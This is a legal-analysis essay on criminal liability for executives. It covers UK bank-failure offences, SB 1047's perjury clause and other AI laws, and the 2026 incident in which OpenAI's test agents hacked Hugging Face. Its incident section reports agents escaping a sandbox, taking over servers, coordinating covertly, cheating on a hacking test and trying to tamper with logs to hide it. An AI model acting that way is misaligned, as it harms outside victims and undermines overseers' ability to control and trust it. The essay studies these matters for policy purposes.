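### The crime of causing a bank to fail

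Parliament also created a crime for the worst cases. Under section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, a senior manager commits an offence if:

- they take or agree to a decision about how the bank does business, or fail to take steps they could take to prevent it;
- they are aware of a risk that the decision may cause the bank to fail;
- their conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in their position; and
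- the decision does cause the bank to fail.

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. As of September 2024, official records showed no prosecutions since the offence came into force in 2016, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Financial Institutions* (2024).

Lawyers had expected this. The barrister Gerard Forlin told the New Law Journal that he would be "very surprised" if anyone was ever convicted, though he thought the offence might discourage recklessness. City A.M.'s *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called it an "unworkable paper tiger". Few British banks have failed since 2016, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about whether prosecutors could win one. But a bank usually fails after many decisions over several years, and it would be hard to show that one of them was the cause.

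The historian James Taylor doubted that Britain needed the offence. Victorian laws already made it a crime to publish false information in a prospectus or balance sheet, and prosecutors had used them to convict bankers who were reckless with shareholders' money. Taylor argued that juries convict more readily for false statements than for recklessness.

A version of section 36 for AI might still be worth having, because it would cover a chief executive who told the truth about terrible test results and released the product anyway. If the law replaced the failure of a bank with the death of a patient, causation would be simpler than at a bank, because prosecutors would have only one decision to examine. If the pump firm's chief executive had read the test report, most of the trial would be about whether the release fell "far below" what a reasonable chief executive would have done. Jurors would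 have no more guidance on that question than in a manslaughter case.

If a committee approved the release, each senior manager who voted for it could be guilty, because the offence covers a manager who "agrees to the taking of" a decision. The head of safety, who asked for a delay, would be at risk of prosecution too, because a prosecutor could argue that they could also have gone to the board.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

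The British government began a review of the system in July 2025 and reported in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). It wants to keep individual accountability and halve the administrative burden. It concluded that several legal requirements do not improve how firms behave.

The main target is the Certification Regime, which requires firms to certify every year that certain staff below senior management are fit for their jobs. It does not involve certifying accounts. Some firms said this meant thousands of assessments a year, and several said the certificate "had become a formality". A small minority said the rule makes staff below senior management feel accountable. Most of the 58 responses came from the financial industry, which pays for the system, so their complaints about cost are better evidence than their view that customers gain little.

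The Treasury also plans to take the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities out of the legislation and leave them to the regulators. Its list of reforms does not include the bank-failure offence. Firms told the Treasury that the threat of personal accountability puts off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. That is a drawback, but it also suggests that executives take the rules seriously even though there have been few fines.

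In October 2026 the regulators proposed to end certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA estimates that its proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, but accepts that they could raise risk by leaving regulators with less information, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The proposals would also let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator, without waiting for its approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reported that lawyers warned this could let in "bad apples". The changes need a new Act, and the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) was before the House of Commons in late November. The FCA hopes to introduce the changes in the second half of 2027.

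The lesson for AI is to require few signatures. Signing a document soon becomes a formality when thousands of people do it every year, but a chief executive who has to sign one before a major release is more likely to read it.

### The Online Safety Act

Britain has already made some managers at technology companies personally liable. The regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires websites and apps to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. When Ofcom demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then commits an offence by refusing to answer or giving false information, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty. The more serious information offences carry up to two years in prison.

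Kingsley Napley (2026) explain that officers are liable for certain other offences under the Act if they consented to or connived in the offence, or if it resulted from their neglect.

Ofcom appears not to have prosecuted any manager so far. It has fined companies:

- £20,000 for a file-sharing service that did not answer a demand for information;
- £950,000 for the provider of a suicide forum, as Hogarth, Dias and Susskind (2026) reported;
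- £600,000 for Youngtek Solutions, over age checks and an information request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications fined Youngtek Solutions GBP 600'000 and issued confirmation decision* (2026).

The offence for named managers covers failures like the file-sharing service's silence, but only where Ofcom has first required the company to name a manager. The offence is also of little use against a company whose managers all live abroad. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Ofcom has fined 4chan, an American message board, £50,000 for failing to assess the risk of illegal content. But putting one of 4chan's managers on trial in London would require extradition. Britain would have the same difficulty with most large AI developers.

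### A certificate for the infusion pumps

A law could require the pump firm to file a certificate before each major release. Two people should sign it, as two people sign a company's accounts. The head of safety would vouch for the tests, and the chief executive for what the firm did with the results.

| Statement | Who signs | An example that would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The firm is releasing the version it tested, apart from the changes listed here | Head of safety | The list leaves out that engineers removed a limit on how far the agent can change a dose |
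| These are all the dosing tests that the firm ran on this version, with every result | Head of safety | The firm ran the test three times and lists only the best run |
| The agent made 3 dangerous errors in 10,000 test doses, and "dangerous" means at least double or at most half the correct dose | Head of safety | The test report shows 5 |
| I have read the test report and every written request to delay the release | Chief executive | The chief executive never opened the report |
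| The hospitals and the regulator have received the test report and those requests | Chief executive | The hospitals received a version without the errors |

The chief executive's statement about reading the report is meant to deal with the defence available to Scrushy, that his finance chiefs had hidden the truth from him. Chief executives know whether they have read a report, even if their staff were hiding things from them. Section 302 contains a similar statement, but Congress attached the long prison sentences to section 906.

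If the engineer miscounted and reported 3 errors when there were 5, neither signer would have lied, and neither should be prosecuted. A head of safety who knew about the other two errors should face the most serious charge. Someone like Abarca, who passes on an assurance without checking it, falls between those cases. Sarbanes-Oxley would not punish that person, but British bank regulators would fine them. An AI law could make signing recklessly a lesser crime with a much shorter maximum sentence.

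The engineer need not sign the certificate. Many companies ask junior managers to sign internal certificates before the finance chief will sign the public one, and a pump firm would be tempted to do the same. This would spread the blame to people who have no say in the release. The engineer is protected because the certificate comes with the full test report, so nobody can quietly remove errors from the report before it reaches the hospitals.

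If the law required a signed certificate before release, the head of safety could refuse to sign instead of only asking for a delay, and the firm could not lawfully release the agent. The firm could appoint someone more willing to sign, so the law should also require it to report any refusal to the regulator.

Prosecutors could bring a case as soon as they found that the signer knew the certificate was false. A legislature could add a longer sentence if the danger that the certificate concealed killed someone, as British law does for self-driving cars.

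### Safety without agreed standards

Accountants have detailed standards for deciding when a company has made a sale or how much an old factory is worth, and outside auditors check the results. AI safety has few agreed standards, so if a chief executive had to certify that the dosing agent was "safe", a jury would have little to judge the claim against, and an honest signer could not know whether it was true.

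Accounting is less exact than this contrast suggests. Scrushy argued before the trial that Sarbanes-Oxley was unconstitutionally vague, and the judge answered that a jury should weigh any unclear standards, according to JURIST's *District court upholds constitutionality of Sarbanes-Oxley Act in first challenge* (2004). But juries in accounting cases can hear from experts who work with the same rulebook, whereas two experts on AI safety could disagree about which tests matter at all.

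A better approach is to have the signer certify facts about the tests rather than the agent's safety. An executive can know that the agent made 3 errors in 10,000 test doses, but can only guess that it makes no more than 3 in every 10,000 real doses. An agent with a true rate of 6 in 10,000 would still make 3 or fewer errors in about 15 per cent of tests of that size, so an executive could in good faith certify a rate half the true one. An earlier version of a 2024 California bill included a certificate for AI developers, which was also difficult to draft.

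One weakness of this approach is that a firm could choose easy tests and report the results accurately. Another is that it could define dangerous errors narrowly. If only one of the 3 errors was a tenfold overdose, a firm that counted only overdoses at least that large could truthfully report one dangerous error. A regulator could set the definition and a minimum list of tests for infusion pumps, because hospitals already know a great deal about how wrong doses harm patients.

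Regulators know much less about testing whether a general-purpose model would help someone make a weapon. A law could at least require the developer to disclose which tests in its own safety policy it had skipped, and any evidence that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. That would make it harder to hide bad results, but a developer that had never written a demanding policy would have no skipped tests to report.

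Updates would also be hard to certify, because a developer may change a model every week, whereas companies file accounts every quarter. Signing a certificate every week would soon become the kind of formality that British banks complained about. The law could instead require a new certificate only for changes that might affect the test results, but then the firm's own staff would decide which changes qualified, and a wrong decision made in good faith would not be a crime.

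Disclosure also protects only people who can act on it. A hospital that reads about the 3 errors can refuse to buy the agent or tell its nurses what to watch for. If someone uses a general-purpose model to poison a stranger, the stranger has no such choice, however accurate the certificate.

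## California's SB 1047: the perjury clause and its removal

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in February 2024. For several months its text required a senior officer of an AI developer to certify "under penalty of perjury" that the developer had complied with the bill. Investors warned that the clause could send developers to jail. Wiener removed the clause in August, and the legislature passed the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

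### The models and harms it covered

The bill applied only to very large models. The April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and others that could be expected to perform about as well. By June, a model was covered only if the computing power used to train it had also cost more than $100 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. Legislators were therefore debating rules for models that did not yet exist.

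The bill also covered only "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on that scale from a model acting largely by itself in a way that would be a crime if a human did it; and other harms of comparable severity.

The bill would almost certainly not have covered the infusion-pump agent, because two deaths are not mass casualties. If the pump firm had built its agent on another company's covered model, that company would have had duties under the bill, but these concerned catastrophes, not wrong doses.

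### What the officer had to swear

The April version of the bill would have required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. If it decided it could, it had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. That was a lot to certify about an untrained model, but the developer could follow a longer list of safety duties instead. A developer that made the claim in good faith and was wrong still counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties.

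A later version from the spring expressly attached the perjury penalty to a yearly certificate of compliance as well, as the California Legislature's summary of that version shows. In June the Assembly committee removed the early safety claim, and the protection for good-faith errors disappeared with it. The developer now had to file a certificate within 30 days of first releasing a model and another every year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the yearly one, which had to contain:

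- the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable, how large they might be, and the outcome of the developer's own assessment;
- the risk that following the developer's safety protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms;
- how the signing officer had checked that the company was complying, including the documents they had reviewed and the tests behind the certificate.

The last item would have been the most useful to a prosecutor. An officer who had listed a test report among the documents reviewed could hardly claim later that subordinates had hidden it, as Richard Scrushy claimed about HealthSouth's accounts. The first two items are forecasts, which are much harder to call true or false. Certifying compliance also involved a judgement, because the bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A jury could disagree with an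 officer who sincerely believed that a risk was reasonable.

### What counts as perjury

Under section 118 of the California Penal Code, a person who certifies something under penalty of perjury commits perjury if they wilfully state as true an important matter that they know to be false. The sentence is two, three or four years under section 126.

Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, told legislators in June that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) called this "categorically false" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He pointed out that making a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model is not perjury, and that nobody commits perjury just because a model causes harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reached the same conclusion.

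Wiener and Brookings were right about Y Combinator's claim, because someone who fails to anticipate a misuse has not made a false statement about it. But Wiener also wrote that criminal liability was limited to people who intentionally lie to the government, which was slightly too narrow. Neither he nor Brookings mentioned section 125 of the California Penal Code, which treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true like one the person knows to be false.

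A careless signer could therefore have been at risk. The California Courts of Appeal (1959) considered section 125 in the case of a witness who said he had been drunk and had relied on what was written on a prescription form. The judges held that he had at least spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something he did not know to be true. They said this might well be perjury and contrasted it with an honest mistake.

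Suppose a developer's testers tried 500 times to get a covered model to give instructions for a biological weapon and succeeded twice. The June version of the bill would have applied to the signing officer roughly as follows.

| What the officer does | Is it perjury? |
|---|---|
| Knows about the 2 successes and certifies that there were none | Yes |
| Has not looked at the results and certifies, without qualification, that there were none | Possibly, under section 125 |
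| Reports the 2 successes and gives an honest opinion that new safeguards will stop users, but the safeguards fail | No |
| Reports every test accurately, but a user later finds a misuse that nobody had considered | No |

The officer who had not looked at the results could have avoided the problem by reading them, or by writing that the statement relied on what the testers had said. Section 125 applies only to unqualified statements. It would have punished roughly the same conduct as that of Carlos Abarca of TSB, whom British regulators fined for passing on an assurance he had not checked well enough.

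### The critics' better arguments

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) described the risk more accurately than Y Combinator did. Its *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* warned that a developer could be jailed for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency. That was correct if the developer knew the description was false.

Wiener sometimes overstated his case too. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) quoted him as saying, "This is not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison." But the perjury clause could have sent an officer to prison for knowingly lying in a certificate, and it would have had little purpose otherwise.

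In its August reply to Wiener, a16z (2024) accepted that perjury requires purposeful conduct but objected to what officers would have to swear to. It argued that nobody can measure the "magnitude" of a catastrophe that has not happened. An officer would have to decide which risks to mention and how to describe them, and the firm said they might face charges for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood".

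The fear about omissions was exaggerated. A prosecutor would have had to show that the officer made a false statement, and a certificate that leaves out a remote risk is not false unless it claims to be complete. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that an answer that is literally true but misleading is not perjury under federal law, and California courts would probably also require a literally false statement. An officer could lie by stating an opinion about a risk that they did not hold, but proving this would usually require something like an email in which they admitted that the danger was much greater.

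a16z was more convincing about how developers would respond. Lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificate safe to sign and much less informative. The firm cited research on financial disclosures which found that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. Wiener had compared the certificate to driving licence applications and tax returns, where people also have to tell the truth. But applicants know their own address, and most taxpayers can look up their income. A chief technology officer cannot look up how likely a model is to help someone cause mass casualties.

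Brookings reported that some critics worried an ambitious prosecutor would abuse the clause. The bill left civil enforcement to the state's attorney general, but any of California's 58 elected district attorneys can charge perjury. After a disaster, one of them might treat an honest forecast as a lie. Brookings replied that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and rarely win, because intent is hard to prove. Prison was therefore unlikely, though a long investigation could still have done an innocent officer a lot of harm. Dishonest officers would also have had less reason to fear the clause.

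### Whether start-ups had to worry

Much of the alarm came from founders whose companies the bill did not cover. a16z argued that it did cover some of them, because a company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) could become responsible for it whatever the training cost. The firm was right that the text then set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. But a company could become responsible only if its fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $30 million if 10^26 operations cost about $100 million.

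a16z also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Brookings answered that this misread the definition of a developer, which included only those who trained or fine-tuned a model with enough computing power.

Y Combinator objected more broadly that the people who abuse AI tools, not the developers, should be responsible for the misuse (quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech brings a big flex to Sacramento*, 2024). This is a reasonable argument against holding developers liable for every harm, but it has little to do with perjury, because only the developer can lie in the developer's certificate.

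### Academics and Anthropic

The academics Brookings quoted focused on the safety standard. Researchers at Caltech thought it "virtually impossible" to certify that no use of a model could cause catastrophic harm. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, said developers would have to predict every possible use. By then the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. The standard still mattered to anyone worried about perjury, because the officer had to swear that the company had met it.

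Anthropic (2024), which the bill would have covered, wrote to legislators on 23 July that it would support the bill if they amended it. The company asked them to remove "criminal penalties or legal terms like 'perjury'", but listed this among minor changes and said only that these were not essential to the bill's main objectives. It cared more about stopping the state from punishing developers for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. However, it accepted that the state should be able to act early against companies that made materially false statements about their safety policies, as long as the penalties were not criminal.

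### What replaced the clause

Wiener's amendments of 15 August removed the perjury penalty. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill "imposes no new criminal liability." The certificate became a "statement of compliance", which developers would send to the attorney general because the amendments also dropped the planned new agency. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. Companies that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model no longer had any duties under the bill.

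The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dropped the perjury penalty but kept most of the other requirements. The same senior officer still had to sign, describe the possible harms and list the documents they had reviewed. According to Brookings, the state's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government would replace the perjury penalty. Brookings thought the change might not make much difference, because courts rarely convict anyone of perjury.

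That probably understates the effect of removing the perjury clause. It was the only part of the bill that threatened a signing officer with prison, and it applied as soon as the officer signed. Under the final text, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, but only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety. If someone discovered a false statement before then, the attorney general could seek a court order against the company but not that penalty. The bill left other laws in force, so a prosecutor might still have charged a lying officer with an existing crime such as fraud.

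Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. One benefit it mentioned was that companies would have to be honest about their safety policies and test results, since nothing then prevented them from making misleading statements about either. The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

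### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

The infusion-pump agent is a good example of what Newsom meant, because it is a specialised system that makes life-or-death decisions and SB 1047 would not have covered it. This gap is a reason to pass another law for such systems, but a poor reason not to regulate the largest models. Newsom himself wrote that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks.

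In his veto message, the governor did not mention perjury or criminal penalties. He called for "severe consequences for bad actors" that were "clear and enforceable", but did not say whether these should include prison. A governor does not have to give every reason for a veto, so the earlier dispute over jail may still have influenced him. Either way, removing the perjury clause was not enough to save the bill.

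### Later laws: fines for companies

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Wiener had also written. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The law does not require officers to make sworn statements, and the attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53.

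This rule is stricter than the perjury clause in one respect. SB 53 can penalise a developer for a false statement that was honest but unreasonable, whereas perjury requires knowledge or at least the recklessness that section 125 covers. But the company pays the penalty, which is far smaller than under SB 1047, where a first violation could have cost $100 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power.

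New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 set civil penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

The European Union's AI Act relies on much larger administrative fines, which a regulator can impose without a criminal trial.

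| Law | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, then 30% | Never (vetoed) |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Fines possible from August 2026 |

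A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe. Its chief executive might lose a bonus or a job over a fine of that size, but would not get a criminal record.

### Offences that do not depend on a lie

The perjury clause, like Sarbanes-Oxley, would not have covered an officer who told the truth about a dangerous model and released it anyway. Other proposals addressed the danger itself. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model federal bill that combined licensing for the most powerful AI with criminal penalties. Licensing would make some cases simple to prosecute, because releasing a model without a required licence is much easier to prove than recklessness. But an executive whose company had obtained a licence would have a good defence if the model turned out to be unsafe.

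Italy took a different approach in Law 132 of 2025, which directed the government to create new offences for failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The failure must create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to national security. The offences are to cover negligence as well as intent, and do not require anyone to have been hurt.

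The offences in these instructions will exist only if a legislative decree creates them, and the government had twelve months to adopt one after the law took effect on 10 October 2025. But the law directly created an offence of harmfully spreading deepfakes, punishable by one to five years in prison.

A decree on these terms could apply to the pump firm's chief executive even if the firm had disclosed all 3 test errors. A prosecutor might argue that the firm should have limited how far the agent could change a dose, or made it wait for a nurse's approval. The chief executive could be guilty even if the nurse caught every wrong dose, provided that patients had been in concrete danger.

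Much would depend on how the decree defined "safety measures". If it referred to a detailed list, such as the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, a developer could check its product against the list before release. Without such a list, judges would have to decide afterward which precautions the developer should have taken, as English juries do in manslaughter cases. The decree would also have to specify who is responsible inside the company. An engineer who proposed a dose limit and was overruled should not face the same liability as the executive who rejected it.

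## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face: criminal law proposed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No OpenAI employee had told them to. A research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack, so a law that punished only unsafe releases would not have covered it. In the following months, lawyers disagreed about whether anyone had committed a crime, and two senators proposed creating a new crime.

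### What happened and what OpenAI's staff knew

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the test in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped the sandbox, guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

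Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee in September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. He said roughly 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to work together, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported. Not intending damage would not help a human hacker much, because breaking into a computer to copy test answers is still a crime.

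OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet when they were not allowed to | An internal team saw this, and saw an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network during the hacking test | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
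| 5 July | Had taken control of an internal software server | Staff discovered this, took the server offline and spent two days on fixes |
| 7 July | | The hacking tests resumed |
| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 19 to 21 July | Broke into other OpenAI systems | Staff noticed on the 19th, told Hugging Face on the 20th and told the public on the 21st |

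OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs. But it says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The warnings had reached different people at different times. Knowledge was similarly divided at Boeing, and that division protected the executives.

OpenAI says that it brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers much less than OpenAI's report, which was published on the same day. The three reviewers, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents found a way to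 cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by attempting to tamper with logs. But OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. All three warnings came before 7 July, so the public evidence of what staff knew comes from OpenAI. A prosecutor could demand the messages that staff sent at the time.

Prosecutors have usually sent executives to prison for deceit, and there is little sign of deceit here. The Gree executives kept quiet about a fire hazard for months, whereas OpenAI told Hugging Face the day after it noticed the suspicious activity. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Without evidence of a cover-up, a prosecutor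 would have to argue that the way OpenAI ran the test was itself criminal.

### Why the hacking law fits badly

The break-in was not homicide, because nobody died, or reckless endangerment, because breaking into a website for sharing AI models did not put anyone at risk of death or serious injury. The obvious charge is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to intentionally cause damage by knowingly transmitting code.

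The agents obtained information without authorisation, but a court would ask what a person or a company intended. OpenAI intended the agents to attack practice targets inside the sandbox, which it was entitled to let them do. Similarly, a locksmith who tests a lock-picking robot in a locked workshop has not intentionally entered the house next door if the robot escapes and breaks in.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) are more optimistic about a prosecution. They are lawyers at Ballard Spahr, which defends companies in such cases, and they point out that one of the CFAA's offences refers to recklessness. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless to run a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and even a restricted link to the outside world.

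A serious weakness in this argument is that the offence requires intentional access. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, such as a hacker who breaks in to look around and crashes the system by accident. If OpenAI did not intend the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers, its recklessness about what they might do there is not enough.

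The two cases that Cohen and colleagues cite do not solve this problem. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers and caused far more damage than he planned. An appeals court upheld his conviction, but he had designed the program to enter other people's computers, so the access was intentional even though the damage was not. The other case is a civil suit over a software update that Porsche sent to customers' cars and that allegedly caused damage. Porsche chose to send the update to those cars, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

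An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The order may make prosecutors more willing to investigate, but an executive order cannot change the elements of a crime.

### Whether earlier incidents prove knowledge

Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". The department's policy supports his view, because it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

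The lawyer Elimu Kajunju, by contrast, thinks that repeated incidents give a developer knowledge. Other incidents have come to light. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta later reported something similar. In September OpenAI said that its agents had also gained access to Australian government systems.

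But an incident proves knowledge only if the developer heard about it before its own agents did the same thing. Anthropic discovered its three break-ins by searching old test records after OpenAI's disclosure. Its staff could not have learned from the OpenAI incident when they ran those tests, because OpenAI had not yet made it public. The break-ins look like repeats only because Anthropic announced them second. Kajunju's argument therefore applies only to tests that a company ran after July 2026, or after it had discovered an earlier break-in of its own.

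OpenAI is in a worse position than Anthropic on this point. It restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its own servers. Its later investigation found that agents doing unrelated work had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. An email showing that the person who restarted the tests knew about both events would be strong evidence of recklessness.

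It would still not prove intentional access, because a person can know that agents sometimes escape without intending them to enter a particular company's computers. A prosecutor would have a real CFAA case if a manager had learned that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems and let them continue because the results were interesting. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone did this.

### Paul Ohm's testimony

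Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that if they took any of the long reports on the attack and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", the result would read like a criminal indictment that included a confession.

Ohm's substitution of employees for the agents describes the gap in the law well, but it doesn't show that OpenAI is guilty. The substitution adds the missing element, because an employee has a mind and can intend a break-in. If employees had broken in for the company's benefit, *respondeat superior* would make OpenAI criminally liable for what they did. The law treats software as a tool, so the agents committed no crime that could be attributed to OpenAI in this way. Even if employees had done it, the company would be convicted under this doctrine, not an executive.

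Ohm relied mainly on civil rather than criminal law. He suggested that victims could use state negligence and product liability law, and regulators could use the rules against unfair or deceptive business practices. He also asked Congress to let victims sue developers and operators whose agents commit cyberattacks, according to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He wanted strict liability for agents that cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule would probably not have applied to OpenAI, because the attack on Hugging Face caused no injuries and a website for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure.

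### The investigations and the lawsuit

No prosecutor had announced criminal charges over the attack by early October 2026. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also subpoenaed the company as part of a wider inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of its models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. State attorneys general often use subpoenas to prepare civil cases, so these do not mean that anyone faces prison.

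On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group is seeking no damages, only a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", though it accepts that the breach was serious. The law generally requires knowing access, so the judge may have to decide whether a company "knowingly" does what its agents do. A ruling would interest prosecutors, although they would have to meet a higher standard of proof.

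Under the usual five-year limit, federal prosecutors could bring a charge until July 2031. OpenAI's technical report would help them in a case against the company, but its admissions would not bind the company's employees, just as Boeing's confession did not bind Mark Forkner.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, the day after the hearing. It would amend the CFAA to make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking, both in criminal and in civil cases. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes its main provisions:

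- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer is liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.
- The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against operators and developers who commit a CFAA offence, attempt one or conspire to commit one.

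The operator test is confusing as described, because recklessness is normally a person's state of mind. Hawley had earlier said he wanted users to be liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On that reading, an operator would be guilty if it knew of a substantial risk that its agent would hack someone and ran it anyway.

The developer test is much stricter. "Should have known" is a negligence standard. Most of the negligence offences in earlier cases were either homicide, which requires a death and a gross failure, or misdemeanours with short sentences, such as the DeCosters' three months. Most first offences under the CFAA carry maximum sentences of one to ten years. If the developer offence carried similar sentences, a person could go to prison for years over a careless mistake that injured nobody. Courts might try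 to avoid this by requiring more than ordinary carelessness, but Congress would do better to set a lower maximum for negligence.

### Whether the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face

The Constitution bars Congress from punishing past conduct under a new criminal law, so the bill could apply to a later attack of the same kind but not to the July 2026 attack.

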